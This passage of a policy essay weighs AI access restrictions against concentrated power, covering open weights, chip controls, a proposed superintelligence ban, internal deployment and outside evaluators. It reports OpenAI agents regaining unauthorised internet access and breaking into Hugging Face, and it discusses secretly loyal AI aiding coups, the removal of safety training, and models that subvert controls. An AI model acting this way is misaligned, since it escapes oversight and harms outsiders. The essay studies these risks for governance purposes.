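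In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, the academic computer scientists Asawa and Gonzalez call for new public-interest institutions that would operate "between secrecy and unrestricted release", for instance by giving trusted researchers secure access to the inner workings of models. They object that the companies now decide which outsiders get access, what they may study and when their access ends. Their plan looks like a less restrictive way to get much of the safety that secrecy offers, since more people could check the companies' claims without giving attackers a model to download. Someone other than the company being examined would have to choose the trusted researchers.

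### Limits on open-weight models and chips

A company can close the account of a customer who uses its model for crime, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. In a warning quoted by The Decoder, AISI described the growing cyber capabilities of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Users can also remove a model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples.

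Other proposals would limit computing power. Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms, because officials can detect, count and withhold chips, and only a few companies make the best ones. They also warned that badly designed limits could threaten privacy and centralise power.

Vinicius Santana Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, is mainly concerned with countries that have few chips. He cites findings that only 30 countries host public cloud services with the processors that advanced AI needs, and that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, but they can download a smaller one and adapt it to their own languages and laws. If other governments stopped developers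 from publishing weights, these countries would have to send their data to a foreign company and accept its terms. Americans would lose less, because they could still use American companies under laws they can vote to change.

David Cole's explanation of why officials detained foreigners after 2001 also applies here, since legislators can restrict what foreigners receive without much harm to their own voters. China may do the same as the United States. In October 2026 it proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and to restrict exports of tools that find weaknesses in programs, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Any country has a good reason to keep such tools from attackers, but the limits would also affect foreign organisations that want to repair their own software.

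Gomes doubts that limits on access will make people safer unless they come with a supervised alternative. He expects users to turn to suppliers that nobody monitors, and cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips in about seven months. People do evade limits, but the limits can still do some good. The smuggled chips were worth only a fraction of the billions of dollars that a single frontier model costs, and chips are scarcer and more expensive when they have to be smuggled.

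He also points out that the experiment with ten examples worked on a closed OpenAI model that customers could adjust, and that it cost less than 20 cents. A ban on publishing weights would therefore leave part of the danger in place. Still, the owner of a closed model can watch for customers who try this and cut them off, which the developer of a published model cannot do.

Gomes would rather build controls into chips. Anyone could download a model, but the hardware would keep verifiable records of large computations and limit unapproved ones. An international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency would supervise the system. This would spread the burden more evenly than a rule that only rich countries can tolerate, though replacing older chips would take time. Some power would still be concentrated, because whoever ran the controls could observe or stop much of the world's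 advanced computing. Gomes recognises that any such system would need to protect civil liberties.

### A ban that binds everyone

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, usually understood as AI that far exceeds human abilities, and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

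Suppose ten companies could each build an AI system with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If all ten build one, the yearly risk is about 1 in 100. A government could cut that to 1 in 1,000 by licensing only one company, or to zero by banning all ten. The licence removes about nine-tenths of the risk and still lets the public benefit from one system. Judged only by total benefits and harms, regardless of who receives them, it may well be the better policy.

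Under the licence, nine companies give up a freedom that the tenth keeps. The tenth company's owners become safer, like everyone else, but they lose nothing and no longer have any competitors. They are like the airline passengers who stayed on board after the airline removed the Muslim men. The ban applies to everyone and gives everyone the same safety, so nobody gives up a freedom for the sake of people who keep it. A general ban is therefore much closer to an intra-personal trade-off.

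Justice Jackson's argument about truck advertisements also supports the ban. Legislators can exclude universities, small companies and foreigners at little political risk. A ban would also restrict the largest AI companies, which can afford lobbyists and advertising, so legislators would need to persuade the public that the danger was serious.

Even a general ban would spread its burden less evenly than a seat belt law does. Very few people could ever build a superintelligent system, so most voters would give up something they never expected to do. They would also give up whatever such a system might have done for them, which would vary from person to person. Someone with an incurable disease might lose her best hope of a treatment, while a healthy person would lose much less. A November 2026 article in *Reason* magazine objected that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If that is right,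 many more people would feel the loss, so the burden would be heavier but more evenly spread.

An American law would not bind companies abroad, either. If five of the ten companies were abroad, a ban in the United States would halve the risk for the whole world. Americans would give up the freedom, while foreign companies kept it and lost half their competitors. Only an agreement among all the countries concerned would avoid this, and each would need a way to check that the others were complying. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to develop technology for this.

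Lord Hoffmann's warning about the Belmarsh detentions also applies, because a restriction can treat everyone alike and still be unnecessary. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. If that would prevent most of the danger, the wider ban would fail the test of least restriction.

### When a disaster would strike everyone

In the earlier example of 500 prisoners, a harmless prisoner lost a year of liberty and gained about a day and a half of life. People whom a government excludes from advanced AI might gain much more life in return, because some of the feared disasters would kill them too. Suppose a restriction cuts the chance that AI will kill everybody from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Someone with forty years left would gain 73 days on average. A scientist who had to go without a frontier model for a year might well accept that exchange for her own sake.

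This important difference from most counter-terrorism weakens Nozick's objection that a person whom the state sacrifices for others gets nothing in return. The scientist does get something of great value in her own life. If the danger is large enough, and the restriction reduces it enough, excluding people from AI starts to resemble making them wear seat belts.

The result depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the restriction reduced the chance of disaster by only 1 in 100,000, the scientist would gain three and a half hours. Asawa and Gonzalez point out that the companies know most about what frontier models can do and could use the safety argument to limit competition. They do not accuse the companies of bad faith, but citizens who must rely on the companies for evidence are in much the same position as the people of Peacestan, whose government asked them to accept a curfew without showing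 them the files.

The case for a restriction also depends on which disaster it would prevent. A cyberattack usually harms particular organisations, and companies that give their best models to chosen defenders protect those defenders first. The chance that AI will kill everyone cannot justify a measure that mainly stops thefts from banks.

Even when everyone gains equally, the excluded scientist can ask why she has to give up the freedom rather than somebody else. People inside the one permitted project also gain 73 days, and they give up nothing. Fewer builders may mean less danger, which would be a reason to limit how many people build frontier models, but not to favour a particular company. A government could offer licences to any organisation that met published safety standards, or choose among qualified applicants by lot. It could also charge for the licence and use the money to help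 the people left out. None of this would protect them if those in control of AI became a danger themselves, and that risk would have to be weighed against the 73 days.

### How much the lost freedom matters

People who lose access to a frontier model usually lose far less than people in detention. A programmer who can't get OpenAI's more permissive model can use a weaker one and is still free. Governments already require licences to handle explosives or fly an aircraft, and few people consider this unjust. Restricting access to a model needs a good reason, but not the exceptional justification needed to lock up an innocent person.

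Some people would lose much more than the programmer. A scientist who studies how frontier models work may have to give up her field if she cannot examine one, and many philosophers count freedom of scientific inquiry among the basic liberties. Konwinski writes that universities have little access to the most advanced systems, though they produced much of the research behind those systems. The public would also lose independent experts who could tell it whether a restriction is working.

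Countries that rely on foreign AI could also lose some control over their own public services. Gomes cites figures showing that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold in two years, so poorer countries may be able to afford access to foreign models. But a government that runs its schools or clinics on another country's AI depends on decisions its citizens cannot influence. Asawa and Gonzalez cite a 2026 American government directive to suspend access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brazilian voters would have no say in such a decision, even if Brazilian hospitals relied on the models. For these countries, access to AI is partly a matter of self-government, which is closer to a civil liberty than to a convenience.

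Officials may also need serious powers to enforce limits on a minor freedom, as Gail Atwater's arrest over a seat belt showed. To enforce limits on chips or published weights, they might monitor data centres, search homes and offices, and prosecute people for sharing files. People who would lose little by giving up a particular model may still lose a great deal by becoming subject to those searches. The burden of a restriction includes what officials may do to people who break it or are suspected of breaking it.

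### Moonshot's milder measure

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, offers a rare chance to compare a restriction with a milder alternative. The company introduced it on 23 October 2026, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the full weights by 4 November. Before publishing them, Moonshot tried to make the model less useful to attackers. It removed hacking-related material from the training data and the simulated tasks used to train the model, but kept general programming skills. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne.

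Moonshot then measured how often several models could exploit real software flaws in a controlled setting. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a competing open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

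The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 per cent to 19 per cent. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. The new training raised the score by 47.7 percentage points, and would have raised it by 57.2 without the removal, so Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase. The company probably could not have prevented much more while keeping the model good at programming, since finding flaws in software takes many of the same skills as writing software.

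Attackers could already use DeepSeek's model, which scored higher than the one Moonshot released. Moonshot therefore achieved its aim on this test, at least among open models, and publishing the weights may have added little danger. Publishing the version that scored 90.5 per cent would probably have added more. But this reasoning is risky if the whole industry adopts it, because each company can cite a competitor's model to justify publishing its own.

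The removal also did not keep the released model far behind the closed ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither could complete the hardest. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. In July AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, so K3.1 Pro was about as far behind as one would have expected without the removal.

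These scores don't show how much harm attackers will do with the model, since real targets may have people watching for intruders. They also don't show whether a user could restore the missing skills with further training, which should be harder than removing safeguards but may not be very hard. A model's refusals offer little protection. TechInformed reports that the safeguards of the earlier Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting attacks when British and American government agencies tested it.

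The removal also harms defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably also worse at finding the ones that need repair. This harm is small compared with what a publication ban would do to a country without its own chips, but the gain in safety is also small.

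Delaying the release of the weights might do better. Moonshot made the model available through its own service twelve days before the deadline it had set for the weights. If it had waited six months instead, people in Brazil could have used the model in the meantime, though not on their own computers, and organisations everywhere could have used it to find and repair flaws. Moonshot could have cut off customers who used it for attacks. The benefit would depend on organisations making the repairs, and the attacks that Britain's cyber agency described suggest that many would not. But because nobody can recall weights that turn out to be dangerous, it may be safer to start with a delay, which a government can end if it turns out to be useless.

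## Whether those who control AI would themselves be a danger

Keeping advanced AI in a few hands may protect everyone else from criminals and accidents, but it can't protect them from the people who control it. Anyone who accepts the power critique will count that danger against the restriction. All four kinds of proposal create some of this danger, because even a general ban needs an agency to enforce it. The danger is probably greatest if one government runs the only project, since it would then control both the police and the most capable AI.

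Locke objected to absolute rulers because their subjects had nobody to appeal to. But such rulers still needed their subjects to fight, collect taxes and keep the accounts, whereas a ruler with sufficiently advanced AI might not need them for this.

### People who can refuse an order

Soldiers and officials sometimes stop an abuse of power by refusing to take part. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and his supporters had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal does not always work. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and the army cleared the streets anyway.

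In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at the company that builds the systems could instead make them secretly loyal, so that they behave normally until they can help that person take power. These systems might also pass the loyalty on to other systems they help build. A small group could also have exclusive use of AI that is better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking.

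The fewer people a coup needs, the less likely it is that one of them will stop it by refusing to cooperate. Suppose, for illustration, that a coup needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody stops it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plotters need only ten people, that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

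The first figure is too optimistic because real soldiers are more likely to obey when they see their comrades obey. Copies of a single AI model are an extreme case, because if one copy will follow an order, the others probably will as well. This uniformity could also make AI safer than an army. If a developer trains a model to refuse to help with a coup, a ruler who depends on it may lose his whole workforce at once. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to train models to obey the law and let outsiders test them for secret loyalties, and they want armed forces to avoid relying on a single supplier. But anyone who can retrain a model may be able to remove its refusals, and the people who run the only advanced project could certainly do so.

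AI will probably replace office staff before it replaces soldiers, since a program can write code or read intercepted messages but needs a robot to guard a street. Replacing office staff would be enough for some kinds of abuse. The FBI needed agents to write COINTELPRO's anonymous letters, and any of them could have told a newspaper. This check was weak, since the public learned of the programme from burglars instead, but without the agents it would not have existed.

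### Systems that only insiders can use

AI companies usually have their newest systems before anyone else can use them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call it internal deployment when only the organisation that developed a system can use it. They expect companies to keep some of their best systems to themselves for longer, and perhaps permanently, because a system that speeds up AI research may be worth more as a private tool than as a product.

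Outsiders can test a public model and complain about it, but they can't do this with an internal one, which may also lack the usual safeguards. For research, companies use some models that comply with every request, including harmful ones. Employees may also be able to change a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each request. Stix and colleagues mention a report that the system prompt of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, once included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seemed to confirm it. Outsiders had a chance to notice because Grok was a public product, but they would have none if executives gave a similar instruction to a model that only the executives used.

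An internal system could also help a company gain a lead over its competitors without outsiders noticing. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. In their example, AI systems doing research triple this rate of improvement, so the requirement falls to a ninth each year, and the company makes a year's ordinary progress in six months. It then uses the improved system to speed up research again. Because the gains come from software, the company does not need to build new data centres that outsiders would see.

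Recent evidence suggests that a speed-up of this size is realistic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The match with the invented example is loose, because METR measured the models' overall improvement, which depends on new chips as well as algorithms. Faster progress also does not show that anybody at Anthropic is misusing it.

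Stix and colleagues describe how misuse might start with an executive and a few trusted researchers getting unrestricted access to the company's next AI system, perhaps for a good reason such as preventing leaks. They use it for ordinary business, then gradually for their own purposes. An ordinary corporate scandal leaves behind documents and employees who know what they did, but an AI system could do the work with few witnesses and few records. A company might also gain power without planning to if a government came to depend on its AI for intelligence or defence.

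These are scenarios rather than findings, and Stix and colleagues admit that there was little public information about how companies use internal systems. A more recent incident shows that unreleased systems can harm outsiders even when nobody at the company intends it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for public oversight of OpenAI, describes how AI agents at the company regained unauthorised internet access, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and carried out more than 17,000 actions in one weekend. OpenAI's employees had decided how to test and supervise an unreleased model whose abilities they did not know. Hugging Face bore part of the risk without any say in those decisions.

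### One Western project or several

The power critique shows that the dangers of concentrated control should count when comparing it with the alternatives, but not that such control is wrong. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, makes this comparison in some detail by examining what would change if the United States and its allies merged their leading AI projects into one.

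| Factor | Likely effect of a single project | What might cancel or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western developers | Less racing, because no rivals remain | Teams inside the project might compete, and regulation could slow separate companies too |
| Racing with China | Unclear; pooled chips could give the West a bigger lead and more time to pause | China might also merge its projects, and a project founded to beat China might find it hard to pause |
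| Theft of models | Harder to steal, with fewer systems to guard and more government help | Thieves would try harder and start earlier, and the government could help separate companies too |
| Concentration of power | More concentrated, with no Western competitor and closer ties to the government | Legal limits and a duty to sell access, if the project respected them |

Competition between AI companies does some good even when it is dangerous. Rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and have to sell their products to keep up. A single project would not have these incentives. A government could order it to sell access and publish its risk analyses, but Forethought argues that such rules are easier to abandon than practices a company needs to survive. Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably make a project follow its rules once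 the project had become very powerful.

Their best guess is that merging would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They are more confident that the question is very unclear, and that nobody should feel sure a merger would be good. They also list ways they could be wrong. For example, regulation might fail to slow the race among separate companies, China might not speed up much in response to a merger, or a good version of a single project might be easier to achieve than a good version of several.

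Theft is one of the main points they might be wrong about, because thieves need to succeed only once. If five companies each have a 5 per cent chance of losing their best model, the chance that at least one does is about 23 per cent. A single project with the same security would have a 5 per cent chance. That advantage would disappear if thieves with only one target tried hard enough to raise the project's risk to 23 per cent. Forethought expects China in particular to try harder, so a merger might do more to keep models from terrorists and small states than from China.

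Another possible mistake concerns the risk that people lose control of AI altogether. Suppose a merger would reduce that risk by a tenth but add 1 percentage point to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 5 per cent will oppose the merger, because it removes only half a percentage point of that risk, while someone who puts it at 30 per cent will support the merger, because it removes three. At 10 per cent, the reduction in one risk equals the increase in the other. The Forethought paper puts the risk of losing control below 10 per cent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates, and also expresses doubt that a merger would reduce it much. People who agree about how power corrupts can therefore disagree about a merger because they differ on how dangerous AI is.

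Supporters of a single project might also say that excluded people would only have to wait a few years, since technology spreads. But if the people inside the project use those years to entrench themselves, the others may never catch up. It is uncertain how long insiders would have. At hacking, Moonshot's open model matched an Anthropic model about five months older. If rivals outside the West stayed that close, a single Western project would have less of a monopoly to abuse, but it would also do less to keep dangerous AI from spreading. But a project that released nothing might be much further ahead than outsiders could tell.

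Forethought suggests compromises between one project and several. A central project could train and test the basic models, then let many companies adapt them and sell access. Companies could instead stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Or the leading company could have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. All these plans would leave some power with a central authority, but several organisations would have the skill to notice if it cheated.

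### Using the argument about liberty directly

Jeremy Howard, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group fast.ai, made an early version of the power critique in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. The essay responded to a proposal to license the development of the most capable models. His main argument is that licensing fails when it seems most necessary. If AI becomes dangerous enough to threaten society, the few organisations with full access will have enormous power over everyone else, and if it never becomes very dangerous, there is little need for such heavy restrictions. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development open.

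Howard is right that a monopoly on AI becomes more dangerous as the technology becomes more powerful, but so does wide access. Suppose one person in ten million would use a model to start a deadly epidemic. If a billion people have the model, about 100 will try. If only ten people have it, the chance that any of them will try is about one in a million, though those ten may be able to dominate everyone else. His argument therefore does not show which danger is greater.

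Few people think every citizen should have a nuclear weapon, and the world has survived for decades with a handful of nuclear powers. But a president can't use a bomb to run the tax office or follow a journalist. Advanced AI might do both, so a monopoly on it would be more useful against a ruler's own people than a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

Contributors to the EA Forum, a website for people interested in effective altruism, have argued that extreme restrictions can themselves cause the irreversible harm they are meant to prevent. People who want such restrictions often say that an AI disaster would be permanent, so the world can't rely on learning from its mistakes. But a world government with the power to watch every computer might also be permanent, especially if it used AI to find its opponents.

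Enforcement may also have to expand over time. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing power needed for a dangerous system to a third each year, a system that takes $1 billion of computing today will take about $4 million in five years and $17,000 in ten. Inspectors could begin with a few large data centres but would eventually have to examine ordinary offices. This assumes that progress continues at the same rate under the ban, though a ban on research would probably slow it. Even so, a restriction that people accept because it affects only a few companies could later affect many others.

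The argument is strongest against measures that nobody could undo. A one-year pause that lapsed unless a legislature renewed it would be much less risky, though it might also accomplish less. The risk of irreversible harm on both sides doesn't justify inaction, because governments can choose measures they can later reverse.

In his July 2026 essay *All Watched Over*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, compares AI safety with earlier threats to national security. He notes that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period and that the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there. In both cases, he writes, people later realised that the loss of freedom had not been worth it. He concludes that "no one entity should be in charge" of advanced AI, including a safety-conscious company or the AI itself.

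The NSA comparison is helpful because the terrorist threat was real, yet collecting telephone records in bulk did little to stop it. Someone can likewise take AI disasters seriously and still ask whether a particular restriction would prevent one. Barak wants people to invest in safeguards while checking how large the risks are and whether the methods work.

But people judged those earlier policies in hindsight. If spies or terrorists had done more damage than expected, the country could still have changed its policy. A large enough AI disaster might leave nobody to do so, and even careful observers might see little evidence of it beforehand. Barak's examples are also failures, and a fair sample would include precautions that worked, such as stronger cockpit doors. The examples are a good reason to demand evidence from people who ask for control, but they do not show how much evidence is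 enough.

Barak also accepts that more computing power makes AI more capable, so power may become concentrated by default. He thinks people can still choose to distribute it, but that centralised means are unlikely to lead to a decentralised future. This is the hardest part of his position to put into practice, because leaving the market alone will not spread power if only a few organisations can afford the largest data centres, and a government that forces companies to share will need some power of its own. Barak works for one of those organisations, though he says he speaks only for himself.

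### How an AI company differs from a state

Most arguments for civil liberties concern governments, which can imprison people, collect taxes and raise armies. A company can do none of these things. Its customers can leave while it has competitors, and people it has wronged can sue. The American government can also direct a company to suspend access to its models, as it did with Anthropic in 2026. Locke's objection does not yet apply to AI companies, because a court they do not control can still judge their disputes.

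Citizens, however, can restrain a government in ways they cannot restrain a company. They can vote a president out, but only directors and shareholders can remove most chief executives. In the United States, the constitutional rights to due process and free speech generally limit the government, not companies. Stix and colleagues therefore worry that companies could acquire capabilities that only states once had, such as advanced cyberweapons, without being subject to elections or constitutional limits.

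The law does reach some decisions inside companies. When OpenAI restructured, state attorneys general secured commitments from it about safety and security. According to Not For Private Gain, safety and security is the one area where OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept total control, so the nonprofit has to answer for the attack on Hugging Face. This legal check exists because OpenAI began as a charity, and officials would have less hold over a company that had always been an ordinary business.

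A court can check a company only if the government is willing and able to enforce the court's orders. If the army and the intelligence agencies could not work without one company's AI, ministers might hesitate to punish the company. It would then have some of a state's power without having taken it by force. Checks on a government could weaken too. A president who controlled the only AI project would still face elections and judges, but he could use the AI to find his critics' weaknesses and hide what he was doing.

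Whether a company or a government controls AI therefore matters less than whether anyone else could stop whoever controls it. Several competing companies, under a government that depends on none of them, are easier to restrain than a monopoly or a merger of company and state. But the companies may also race each other, and that danger counts against the arrangement.

### Evaluators inside the companies

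One way to limit these dangers is to let independent people see what happens inside AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. By late November both companies had started acting on these promises.

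| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff, agreed for each assessment |
| Length | Ongoing, according to the promise | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Company's control over publication | Cannot veto conclusions; can require redactions | Can request redactions of confidential information, and delays |

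Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators are meant to compensate for this by seeing the secret material and publishing reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team has company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic cannot block METR's findings.

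METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models was an early test of how much such evaluators can tell the public. METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. The report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice that METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers.

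This is a plausible reason, since publishing research secrets could make the race more dangerous. But Anthropic also makes money from these secrets, and readers can't tell how much each reason explains a particular cut. The missing evidence matters more because, according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion had they read it.

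The public still learned something from METR's access that it would not otherwise have known. In August Anthropic had announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of the same document was less definite, with a central estimate just under two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

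In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point. It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A company that could silence its evaluators would probably have preferred not to let them publish this.

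Two months earlier, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) had answered its own question with a flat no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. SE Gyges thinks that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The November reports weaken this criticism, because METR did publish findings that were awkward for Anthropic. They do not answer SE Gyges's other objection that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. A bank, by contrast, cannot send its supervisors away because it dislikes their report, and they are backed by a government that can punish the bank.

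OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a separate task for each of the four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest training run of one kind. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

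The rules on conversations with employees are the most restrictive. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research explains that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. This protects the company from false rumours. It also means that an employee who privately warns Apollo about a senior colleague may have to find documents to prove it.

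Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. This right is an improvement on ordinary secrecy. Under COINTELPRO, the public did not know there was anything to ask about. Here, readers know that evidence exists, who has seen it and roughly how much is missing, so a legislature would know what to demand.

### Whether evaluators solve the secrecy problem

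The company is still Sagar's gatekeeper, because it decides what stays secret. Evaluators can dispute its conclusion, but readers have to trust them because they can't check the evidence themselves. Most of the evidence therefore remains secret, though slightly more people can see it. Adding evaluators is useful if they are competent and have less to gain than the company from hiding bad news. It would be more useful if several groups saw the same evidence, since they would be less likely to make the same mistake or share the same loyalties.

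Delayed publication could solve part of the problem. Research secrets lose much of their commercial value once competitors catch up, which has sometimes taken only months. A company could agree to publish the redacted evidence after two years unless an outside judge found that it would still help attackers. Readers could then check whether the redactions had been honest, much as Sagar hopes a new government will expose what the old one concealed. Publication would come too late to prevent a coup during those two years, but companies would have a reason to redact less if they expected the missing passages to come out.

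Evaluators could also miss a company's leaders misusing its AI. Apollo's four questions at OpenAI are about AI that disobeys the company: whether training encourages a model to subvert its controls, whether tests can provoke it to, whether it has tried to during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. A model that obediently helped an executive gather power would pass on all four. METR's broader access at Anthropic makes it more likely that somebody would notice, and Amodei's promise includes checking whether the company keeps its commitments. But METR's first two reports were about the speed and risks of AI research rather than misuse by Anthropic's leaders.

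To catch an executive misusing AI, evaluators would need to know who had used the most capable internal systems, for what purpose, and with which safeguards. Stix and colleagues recommend rules that give employees different levels of access, a board to oversee internal use, and reports to government agencies about what internal systems can do. But a board would do little to restrain a chief executive who appointed it. Outsiders could instead read the access records, and a company could require two people from different departments to approve any use of a model without safeguards. Neither measure would reveal research secrets to competitors.

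Evaluators would also need some influence over how companies respond to their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when they make decisions. A law could require a company to stop using an internal system until it had answered a serious finding, and could forbid it to expel the evaluators who made the finding. At present, companies set most of the terms. OpenAI's assessments end after weeks or months, while its control over its models has no end date. By the test of expiry, a fair arrangement would make a company's permission to keep a powerful system to itself lapse unless outsiders renewed it.
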